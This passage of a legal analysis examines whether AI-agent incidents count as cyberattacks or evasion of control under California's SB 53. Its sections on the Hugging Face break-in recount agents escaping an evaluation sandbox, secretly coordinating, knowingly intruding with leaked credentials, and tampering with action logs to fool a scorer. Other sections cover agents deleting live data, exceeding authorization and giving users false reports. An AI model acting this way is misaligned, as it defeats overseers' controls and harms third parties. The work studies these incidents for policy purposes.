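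The most reasonable reading is that a cyberattack requires a directed effort, by a person or a model, to enter, control or disrupt a computer system without permission from someone entitled to give it, but does not require malice. Proving what a model was trying to do would still raise the difficulties of the functional reading, but the inquiry would be narrower because a court would need to find only that the model was trying to get in.

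### Deleting data and breaking in

On this reading, the hosting company's agent did not carry out a cyberattack when it mistook live systems for test machines. The company had given it access, it used that access for the kind of work the company had assigned, and it wasn't trying to disrupt anything. If damage alone were enough, a faulty software update that damaged systems would also count as a cyberattack.

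The case where the agent wipes live systems to free up disk space is harder to classify. The agent still has valid access, but its reasoning identifies the deletion as outside its instructions, and it destroys the systems on purpose to make room. A human in its place would be an insider rather than an intruder. People sometimes call insider sabotage a cyberattack, and NIST's definition includes destruction among an attacker's possible purposes. But a saboteur usually wants the system to fail, while this agent needed only disk space, which a spare disk could have provided equally well.

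A court could rule either way on whether the wipe was a cyberattack. If it ruled that it was, the clause would cover the loss. The list of crimes almost certainly does not cover it, because destroying data is so hard to treat as theft.

An agent that enters a system without permission looks more like an attacker, even if it means no harm. But it is hard to decide what counts as permission when the system checks only a password. Railway's system accepted the PocketOS agent's token, but that does not show that anyone had agreed to the deletion.

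Even so, the agent's use of the token is a weak example of a cyberattack, because the token and the data both belonged to PocketOS and the agent was working for PocketOS at the time. An employee who borrows a colleague's key to get into his own employer's store room has broken a rule, but few people would say he had broken in. The term "cyberattack" would fit much better if the agent had found a customer's password and used it to enter the customer's own network, and better still if it had defeated a security control meant to keep it out.

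### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used other people's passwords and defeated security controls to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports on the break-in were published on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the company's own investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they found when OpenAI let them study the agents' messages and reasoning, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

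The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, but meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from each other. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service, and then a way to get online. Roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

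Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the flag through a shortcut, but they believed an automated scorer would check their method and fail them for cheating.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents were wrong about the scorer, as OpenAI's version never checked how an agent had found its flag. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores.

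The attack therefore resulted from a mistake about a scoring rule. The agents were not confused about whose systems they were entering, though early coverage suggested that they might have been. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote in a subheading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents' reasoning, which OpenAI published in August, contradicts the subheading. One agent wrote that they were attacking a third party with a leaked token, and that this was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky. It then added "Yet goal solution". Another wrote that they should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted the go-ahead on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

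Wijk and colleagues found that this awareness was widespread. In their account, the agents realized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and because they tended to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part. Carreira's remark may still be correct, since an intruder can take care not to break anything.

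These findings are limited because OpenAI set the period the three researchers could examine, and they had six days on its premises. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The percentages could therefore be somewhat wrong. The quoted lines are better evidence, because the agents being studied wrote them during the attack and not in answer to an angry question afterwards.

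The break-in easily fits the ordinary meaning of "cyberattack". The agents worked for days to get into another company's systems, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI calls the incident evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says OpenAI told the models to hack, but not "to leave the building". The statutory text doesn't require a human attacker or a wish to do damage, and a court could exclude the event only by insisting on one or the other.

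The programmer Simon Willison nevertheless called the attack accidental in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). That description makes sense for OpenAI, which did not want its agents to attack anyone, but the agents themselves were engaged in harmful goal pursuit. The cyberattack clause would very probably cover the break-in if it had cost more than $1 billion and no human had been meaningfully supervising it.

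The clause may cover damage that an agent causes by mistake, if the mistake happens during an attack. SB 53 counts property damage "arising from a single incident" in which a model carries out a cyberattack, and it doesn't require the model to have intended or expected the damage.

OpenAI describes a small example in which heavy activity by the agents had destabilized the internal service and caused an outage by July 4, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's summary doesn't suggest that the agents wanted this, and the outage can't have helped them, since they kept their messages on that service. If intruding agents overloaded a payment network in the same way and destroyed records worth $2 billion, the loss would be an accident caused by a deliberate intrusion. Similarly, Anderson stole the car deliberately, and the death he said he had tried to avoid counted as murder.

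### Real companies mistaken for practice targets

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) grouped this disclosure with OpenAI's under the heading "unprecedented hacking incidents".

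If a misconfigured test leaves a real company accessible to a model, the model may mistake the company for part of the exercise and attack it. This kind of accident did not occur in the Hugging Face case.

The human equivalent is a security tester who is hired to break into a client's network but mistypes one digit of the address and breaks into a stranger's instead. She intends to break in, but she honestly believes she has the owner's permission. She would probably have a good defence under section 502, California's computer crime law, which punishes people who act knowingly and without permission.

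The cyberattack clause doesn't depend on whether she has committed a crime. The stranger's staff would see an intruder using an attacker's methods to take control of their machines, and they would call it a cyberattack without knowing what she believed. If a model did the same thing, a court could reasonably call that a cyberattack too.

This is the best argument for counting an honest mistake as a cyberattack, because the effort to break in is deliberate and only the belief about permission is false. The opposing argument is that permission separates a test from an attack, so a model that believes it has permission isn't trying to attack anyone. Whether either argument applies to Anthropic's models depends on what their reasoning contained. A model that noticed signs that its target was a real company and carried on would be in much the same position as OpenAI's agents.

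### What it means to evade control

Suppose the manager at the hosting company tells the agent to leave the live systems alone until Monday, and it deletes one on Saturday. It has disobeyed an instruction. If it uses a password that nobody meant it to have, it has exceeded its permission. She can still shut it down in both cases, but not if it revokes the login that her engineers use to stop it.

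The verb "evade" fits the agent that locks the engineers out, because to evade something is to get away from it or avoid it, usually with some effort. A driver who takes a back road to avoid a checkpoint has evaded the police, whereas one who speeds past a police car has only broken the law. SB 53 uses a related phrase when it requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" when they use their models internally.

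The code freeze that Replit's agent ignored was an instruction in a conversation, so breaking it looks like disobedience rather than evasion. Lemkin could still end the session, and there is no sign that the agent ignored the freeze to escape his supervision. One could still call it evasion, because an instruction may be the only control a user has. The false reports the agent gave him come closer to evasion, because a user who doesn't know what an agent has done can't correct it.

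An agent also doesn't evade control if the barrier meant to restrict it is missing. A bug may leave a read-only mode switched off, or a misconfigured test may leave a connection open, and an agent can use the resulting access without trying to get around the people in charge.

OpenAI's agents did make that effort. After the outage in early July, the company blocked a route that agents had used to gain higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the internal service. Agents then got around the repaired barriers by finding new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, which is evasion by any definition.

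Evasion normally involves a purpose, but that purpose can be something other than freedom. OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions to pass a test. Harm that results from evasion can therefore be an accident from the developer's point of view and still satisfy the control clause.

An honest misreading might also satisfy the control clause. Suppose the manager types "don't let anything interrupt the clean-up", meaning other software. The agent takes her literally and revokes the engineers' login. It then mistakes live systems for test machines and starts to wipe them, and the engineers can't stop it. The agent represents itself as following orders throughout, so the developer could argue that it never left its user's control and that she gave it a bad instruction. But the clause concerns what the model does, and this model has taken away people's means of stopping it. If a court called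 that evasion, the billion-dollar wipe would count even though it was a mistake.

### The boat and the broom

The Assembly analysis of September 2025 is the best evidence for a broader reading. Under the heading "Loss of control", the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a program that Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was developing to play a boat-racing video game. The program learned to drive in circles in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. The committee compares it to the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water as ordered until it floods the workshop. The committee warns that such misalignment "could prove catastrophic" as AI takes on critical roles in society.

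The boat and the broom each pursue a goal slightly different from the one their owners had in mind, but neither disobeys anyone. If that counts as loss of control, so do many cases of misread instructions, perhaps including that of the agent that wiped live systems because its manager had written "everything".

But the clause covers a model "evading" control, and the committee distinguished evasion from malfunctions. Its next paragraph begins, "Beyond malfunctions, some AI have exhibited rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight". The examples that follow all come from tests. In one, GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off a website, and claimed to be a human with poor eyesight. In another, a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer intended for its successor.

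The July draft also treated evasion as separate from malfunction. It would have required developers to test for risks from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading the control" of their developer or user. Both documents suggest that a model can be out of control without having evaded anyone. In Goethe's poem, for example, the apprentice loses control of the broom because he has forgotten the spell, not because the broom has evaded him.

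Committee analyses are only evidence of what the Legislature meant, and the September bill no longer contained the July list of risks, so a court could still choose the broader reading. It would then have to explain what the rest of the definition adds, because courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. If a model evaded control whenever it did something that its developer and user didn't want, that would already cover any theft or killing that an agent committed on its own initiative. It would also cover the acts resembling manslaughter and vandalism that the Legislature left off its list.

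The broader reading would not make the list of crimes entirely redundant. The list would still be needed for an agent whose user tells it to defraud pensioners and then leaves it unsupervised for a month, since that agent is doing what its user wants. But it would be strange for the Legislature to choose four crimes carefully for obedient agents and then count every kind of harm by disobedient ones. The narrower reading is stronger. A model evades control when it gets past people's means of restricting, monitoring or stopping it, not when it makes an ordinary mistake or ignores an instruction.

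### Whether developers had to report these incidents

A press release on the California State Senate website gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of incidents that developers would have to report under SB 53. The enacted categories are much narrower. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the categories to it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and pointed out that three of the four require actual harm. Nobody was hurt in the break-in, and the financial loss was limited.

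Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July draft also covered "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. Under that wording, OpenAI might have had to report the break-in, and Anthropic might even have had to consider reporting a loss as small as PocketOS's. Under the enacted version, even widespread property damage from a loss of control would not have to be reported if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed under $1 billion.

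Deception is the only category that requires no harm. The model must deceive its frontier developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Replit's agent gave false reports to Lemkin, a user, and neither he nor Replit had developed the underlying model, so the category would not apply.

The Hugging Face case is closer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, Wijk and colleagues reported that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% succeeded in some cases, though only in small trials.

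The agents' stated reasons for tampering always concerned the automated scorer, never the humans at OpenAI. The company could therefore argue that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not "to subvert" its monitoring. But the records belonged to OpenAI, and an agent that falsifies them to influence the scorer also misleads anyone else who relies on them, including a human investigator.

The law's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking against assigned targets, so Arnold and Llerena consider it arguably outside the exclusion. The definition of catastrophic risk has no such exclusion and covers a developer's "development" and "use" of its models, so a test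 that killed 60 people would still count.

Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", would be the hardest to satisfy. They considered this break-in far removed from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. They also noted that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential consequences of its actions, so such an increase alone can hardly satisfy the condition.

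The condition also depends on the two undefined phrases, "cyberattack" and "evasion of control", because both are part of what makes a risk catastrophic. Agents that escaped their restrictions and attacked another company did both, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". Whether OpenAI should have reported the break-in is harder to decide than it seemed in July.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the Office added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". These statements are the closest officials have come to applying the act to a real incident, but they settle little about its wording. Mission Local gives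 no reasons for Snow's view, though the small loss would explain most of it. He also spoke 16 days before the evidence of tampering became public.

No company is publicly known to have reported a 2026 incident to the Office. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that contact may not have included a report under SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of that summer's disclosures, from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, triggered the law.

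The lack of public evidence proves little, because Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center lets developers file these reports confidentially, and the act exempts them from public records requests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. If the investigation led to a lawsuit under the act, a court might have to decide what the two phrases mean.

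## Size of loss, human oversight and foreseeability

The Hugging Face break-in fits the ordinary meaning of both "cyberattack" and "evading control", but the loss was tiny by the standards of SB 53. An accident that falls under one of the act's clauses counts as catastrophic only if the loss is large enough, the risk was foreseeable, and the developer's activity materially contributed to the harm. The cyberattack and crime-analogy clauses also require that the agent acted without meaningful human oversight.

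### What counts toward $1 billion

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed, defines property only as "tangible or intangible property". The definition is circular, but the word "intangible" is a good reason to include data. A company with the only copy of a customer database can use it, sell it and keep it from competitors, but can do none of these once the database is deleted. A developer could reply that intangible property means legal rights, such as patents and bank balances, which survive the loss of a file, but the text does not limit the word in that way.

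The value of the lost data is harder to decide, because the act sets no method for calculating it. Suppose an agent wipes a car rental firm's booking records. If the firm can restore them from a backup in an hour, the damage is roughly the cost of an hour's work, however valuable the records are. Without a backup, a court might use the cost of rebuilding the records from emails and payment histories, or the price a buyer would have paid for them. These figures could differ by a factor of ten or more.

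The total can also shrink after the event. PocketOS's data seemed lost until Railway recovered it a few days later. After a much larger deletion, a developer might have to decide whether to report while engineers are still looking for backups. The act lets the developer amend the report after learning more.

A rental office that turns customers away also loses income, but income it has not yet earned is not obviously its property. SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property", which is narrower than economic loss. One could argue that a database is valuable because of the income it makes possible, so lost income is a fair measure of the damage. That argument is stronger for data that is permanently lost than for data that was missing over a weekend. The narrower reading, which leaves out interrupted business, seems more natural.

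The act expressly excludes a loss in the value of equity. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The exclusion suggests that the drafters thought a falling share price might otherwise have counted as damage to intangible property. If so, a fall in the value of other assets may still count. For example, if an agent sent out a false bankruptcy notice about a company and its shares and bonds collapsed, the exclusion would cover only the loss on the shares.

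Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet the threshold for casualties. Property damage counts separately, so an accident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

### Known losses, CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reported losses from AI agents are far smaller. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) is the largest collection and comes from Cyera, a data security company that sells protection against this kind of risk. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with an AI model, reviewed the results by hand, and counted 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, they say, an AI system caused direct harm with no outside attacker. They classify 65 cases as deletions or destruction of code.

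The numbers are rough. Halamish and Tokarev divide their cases into three categories that add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although its founder had announced a full recovery a month earlier. Some cases, such as stalled robotaxis, may not involve a frontier model.

The biggest loss they put a dollar figure on is a $47,000 bill that an agent ran up by repeating the same steps in a loop. They report three separate bills of exactly that size, so they may have counted one incident more than once. It would take more than 21,000 such bills to reach $1 billion.

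Ordinary software has done far more damage by accident. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on its servers but missed one. On August 1, old code on that server began sending unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that, in about 45 minutes, the system made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million.

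Knight's loss was less than half of SB 53's threshold, and some of it might not count. Knight lost money because it bought shares at one price and had to sell them at a worse one. A developer whose agent did the same could argue that this was a "loss of value of equity", which SB 53 excludes. The better reading is probably that the firm lost cash, which is property, and that the exclusion is about shareholders whose stock falls. The exclusion plainly covers the collapse in Knight's own share price.

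The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was much larger. Microsoft estimated that the faulty update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses. Much of this was lost business, such as cancelled flights, and the files on the affected computers mostly survived. If an agent had caused the outage, a court that excluded lost business could not simply use the $5.4 billion figure.

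The damage might still be large enough. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. If a computer that will not start counts as damaged property, and all 8.5 million needed repair, an average cost of $118 each, which is not much for a technician's time, would bring the total above $1 billion.

Neither failure involved an AI agent, so they are not evidence of how often agents make such errors. They do suggest that a billion-dollar software accident is plausible. In both cases, a company installed faulty software on systems that could act, or fail, faster than people could respond.

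### One update at 4,000 firms

Suppose 4,000 firms use the same agent to tidy their storage. Its developer releases a faulty update, and within hours the agent has deleted live data at every firm. Each firm spends $120,000 restoring data and loses another $180,000 in data that can't be recovered. The total loss is 4,000 × $300,000, or $1.2 billion.

An accidental deletion, however large, would not normally fall under any of the clauses. If the agent also locked out the engineers who tried to stop it, the control clause would apply and only the size of the loss would be in doubt.

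The total is not far above the threshold. If 700 of the firms turn out to have complete backups that cost almost nothing to restore, the other 3,300 have lost $990 million, and the accident no longer counts as catastrophic, even though the agent did exactly the same thing.

Now suppose that half of each firm's $300,000 was only interrupted business. The result depends on what a court is willing to count:

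| Losses counted | Per firm | 4,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Irrecoverable data | $90,000 | $360 million |
| Irrecoverable data and restoration | $150,000 | $600 million |
| Irrecoverable data, restoration and lost business | $300,000 | $1.2 billion |

Without lost business, the same accident would have to hit 6,667 firms to pass $1 billion.

The loss must also arise from "a single incident". The firms' lawyers would call this one incident because it had one cause and happened in one morning. The developer could answer that it was 4,000 incidents, since the agent ran separately at each firm, deleted different files and locked out different engineers. Insurance disputes raise a similar question when a policy limits the payment per "occurrence", and American courts usually count causes instead of victims. A California court could borrow that approach and would then probably treat the faulty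 update as one incident.

The case for treating the losses as a single incident is weaker if the cause is a lasting flaw in the model. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files "in a handful" of cases. The model tried to change a setting that holds a folder's location, and accidentally wiped the user's entire home directory. OpenAI called this an "honest mistake". The same flaw seems to have affected several people in separate sessions. If it affected 4,000 firms over six months, few people would call that a single incident.

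The act's wording supports that distinction. It refers to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, so the incident is the episode in which the model acts. A flaw present since training causes many separate episodes. A court could therefore count 4,000 deletions in one morning as one incident, but not the same deletions spread over half a year, even though the firms lose just as much.

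### What meaningful oversight requires

The cyberattack and crime-analogy clauses cover only conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In ordinary English, this means all three must be absent, so any one of them, if meaningful, would take the conduct outside both clauses. The Legislature did not define "meaningful".

A driving instructor can supervise a learner because she has her own brake pedal. A user who watches an agent's commands scroll past often has no comparable way to stop it. PocketOS's database disappeared in nine seconds after a single request, too fast for a person at the keyboard to react. But if an agent emptied the same database table by table over six hours, a user who was watching could have ended the session. A court might then find that she had supervised the agent, although poorly.

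It is harder to decide whether approval by habit counts as "meaningful" oversight. Suppose a user has approved 300 harmless commands in a row and approves the next without reading it, and the agent then uses someone else's password to enter another company's network. The developer would argue that this is the clearest form of oversight, because the agent stopped for approval and the user could have refused. But the word "meaningful" has to exclude some oversight, and approving a command out of habit without reading it is an obvious candidate.

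The design of the approval request matters as much as how carefully the user read it. If the request said "log in to another company's server with a password found online", she had a real chance to refuse, and her inattention is her own fault. If it showed a long line of code in which only a specialist would have noticed the other company's address, her approval added very little oversight.

Some users give up approvals in advance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its coding models, Codex by default runs commands on a user's computer inside a sandbox that blocks network access and confines changes to the project's folder. A user can approve running a command outside the sandbox. The home directories that GPT-5.6 wiped belonged to people who had turned on full access, which removed this protection. It is hard to describe that one decision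 as oversight of a particular act the agent takes a week later.

The simplest case of missing human oversight is an absent user. Halamish and Tokarev cite a complaint from someone who left Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, unattended for about 40 minutes and said it had deleted large parts of their Windows drive.

Lemkin, by contrast, was present and had told Replit's agent not to change anything. His oversight was probably not meaningful unless he could also see the forbidden change coming and block it, because a prohibition does not stop an agent that ignores it. A developer could argue that a user who gives orders throughout a session is supervising the agent, but the clauses would then cover an agent that had no instructions and exclude one that defied a prohibition.

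The condition applies to the "conduct", which suggests that a court should look at the harmful act rather than the whole session. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a session in which a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). Sol could not find machines with the names the user gave, so it substituted three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

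The user had supervised the original request and objected at the end, but nobody supervised the substitution. If the substitution had been a crime or a cyberattack, the user's earlier approval should not count as oversight of it. The later objection might count, because it may have prevented further damage. In a larger accident, a court might have to separate the losses before a human intervened from those that followed.

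OpenAI also advises users to supervise GPT-5.6 when it works as a coding agent, particularly over long tasks. This advice is sensible, but users may not follow it. A developer assessing catastrophic risk has to consider what users will actually do, and it knows that many leave agents running unsupervised.

The control clause has no oversight condition, so an agent that locks engineers out can evade control even while they watch every step. Good supervision might reduce the loss from such an accident, but it would not take the event outside the definition.

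### When other software shares the blame

Most large accidents have several causes. Techzine, a technology news site, points out that Railway deleted PocketOS's storage volume without a confirmation step, and says the infrastructure played an "equally significant role". If a similar deletion had cost more than $1 billion and met the other conditions, Anthropic might have argued that Railway was to blame.

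SB 53 requires only that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm, so it need not be the sole or main cause. The act doesn't define the phrase, but California negligence law has a similar concept, the "substantial factor". A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial.

Under such a test, two parties can both contribute materially. PocketOS would have kept its database if the agent had not sent the request, and probably also if Railway had asked for confirmation. Railway's part in the loss does not reduce the agent's, just as a driver who hits a pedestrian is still a cause of the injury if the street lamp was broken.

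The act's exclusion for other software does not change this. It covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software", but only "if the frontier model did not materially contribute". This adds little to the main definition, except that it depends on whether the model contributed rather than whether the developer's activity did. A developer can contribute without its model doing so.

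Suppose an agent correctly asks a storage service to delete one old file, and a bug in the service wipes every customer's data. The agent's request triggered the loss, but the same request from a person or a simple script would have triggered it too. The developer would have a good claim to the exclusion. Its claim would be much weaker if the agent had asked the service to delete the whole volume and the service had simply carried out the request.

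The exclusion could apply to the case of the 4,000 firms, depending on whether the model contributed to the deletions. A coding agent consists of a model and ordinary software that passes the model's commands to the computer. If the update changed the model so that it chose live folders for deletion, the model plainly contributed. If the model chose the right folders and a bug in the surrounding software redirected its commands, the developer could invoke the exclusion, even if it had written both the model and the software. Investigators would need the exact commands to tell these cases apart.

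### What developers have measured

OpenAI has published several tests of how often its models destroy data by accident. In February 2026, it reported that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also developed a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes.

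OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, and the GPT-5.6 card in July give these scores for avoiding destructive actions, where 1 would be perfect:

| Model | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 0.73 |

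GPT-5.5 had the highest score in both months, and all three GPT-5.6 models did worse. OpenAI's partial explanation is that earlier models had extra instructions to be careful, both during the test and in use, while it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even when it doesn't have those instructions. Terra and Luna are smaller and cheaper than Sol.

When OpenAI also required the model to finish the task correctly, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44. An agent can avoid destroying anything by doing nothing, so this combined score better measures whether a model can be both useful and careful.

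In a harder test in the April card, models had to undo their own changes after a long piece of work while keeping the user's. GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 for preserving the user's work, compared with 0.53 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.08 for GPT-5.3-Codex, which had done well on the ordinary test. A model that has learned to leave a user's edits alone may therefore still destroy them when it undoes its own.

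In these tests, OpenAI deliberately plants data that the model might overwrite, so a score of 0.83 does not mean that Sol destroys something in 17% of ordinary tasks.

OpenAI instead estimates ordinary behaviour by taking real coding sessions from inside the company and having a new model continue them from partway through. Another model imitates the tools' responses, so nothing real gets deleted. An automated monitor then grades the result from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Level 4 is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

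Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use by its staff. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low and observed no level 4 actions by Sol. It attributes the increase partly to Sol trying for longer when it meets an obstacle. It also says that misaligned behaviour in coding generally comes from overeagerness and from assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. Overeagerness resembles harmful goal pursuit, while assuming permission resembles misreading an instruction.

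The simulation is fairly realistic but not perfect. When OpenAI asked a copy of Sol to pick out the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The newest results are better. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many flags for higher-severity behaviour as Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including unauthorized transactions and data loss, in realistic browsing and office settings. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and Astra's flag rate may be no lower than GPT-5.5's.

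For the purposes of SB 53, the main weakness of all these measurements is that they omit the size of the loss. An unapproved deletion from cloud storage is level 3 whether it costs the user $50 or $50 million.

### How small accidents make a large one foreseeable

A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the act defines neither word and sets no minimum probability. The requirement also affects reporting, because the second kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. If nobody could have foreseen a disaster, a developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized, however great the loss.

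OpenAI could hardly make that argument about accidental deletion in general. Its first system card for Codex said that without a sandbox, and with network access, the agent's mistakes could include "accidental data destruction from a remote database or environment". The GPT-5.3-Codex card warned that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can conceal dangerous commands. The deletions behind these warnings can be evidence of what a later one might do, even if none of them met a threshold.

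However, a developer can foresee that an agent will delete data without foreseeing a billion-dollar deletion. Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks a day and, once in every 100,000 tasks, destroys data worth $300,000. Ten firms lose data each day, at a total cost of $3 million. The losses pass $1 billion in the eleventh month, but they come from thousands of separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

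If an update raised the error rate to one in 250, the agent would destroy data at 4,000 firms in a day and cause $1.2 billion of damage. The earlier error rate would not have predicted this, because it measured how often the agent failed when failures were independent. The size of a catastrophe depends more on whether many copies can fail together and how much each copy can access.

A developer can foresee both, because it knows how many customers use the same model, whether it updates the model for all of them at once, and roughly what access they give it. Small accidents add evidence that the model will sometimes use that access destructively. Knight Capital had a similar warning, which itself cost the firm nothing. Before the market opened on the morning of its loss, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the software, and nobody acted on them.

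Developers have more room to disagree about the word "material", such as whether it covers a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a billion-dollar accident. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected cost of $100,000 a year, which is trivial for a large developer, but the act is about rare disasters, so the Legislature presumably didn't mean to exclude them for being rare. A developer has a better reason to call the risk immaterial if it releases updates gradually and can stop them after the first few deletions.

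Even then, the foreseen incident must be of a listed kind. A hundred accidental deletions make a larger accidental deletion foreseeable, but that larger deletion would usually still fall outside the definition. Small acts of unauthorized access, even when no data is lost, give a developer more reason to assess the risk of a costly cyberattack than a hundred wiped test folders would. In another case from the GPT-5.6 card, a remote job could not read its files, so Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials and copied some of them to another machine to get the job running again. The user had asked it to keep the job going but had not authorized this. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone lost data.

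## Laws with broader wording, and whether accidents should count

The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill that covered far more before they settled on four listed crimes. Both bills counted a model's largely unsupervised conduct if the same conduct by a human would have been any crime in the state's criminal code that requires "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". Under that wording, a fatal accident could have counted even if a person in the agent's place would not have been guilty of murder. In New York, some accidental destruction of property might have counted too.

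### California's SB 1047

Governor Newsom vetoed the California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 over concerns that it could stifle innovation, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). The bill's final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), calls a catastrophe a "critical harm" and recognizes four kinds:

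- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and does something that would be one of these crimes if a human did it;
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

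An accident could meet these conditions of size and oversight more easily than SB 53's. In the example of the faulty update at 4,000 firms, the loss was $1.2 billion with lost business and $600 million without it, so it exceeded $500 million either way. A user who watches commands scroll past but can't stop them gives an agent "limited" supervision, whether or not a court would call it meaningful.

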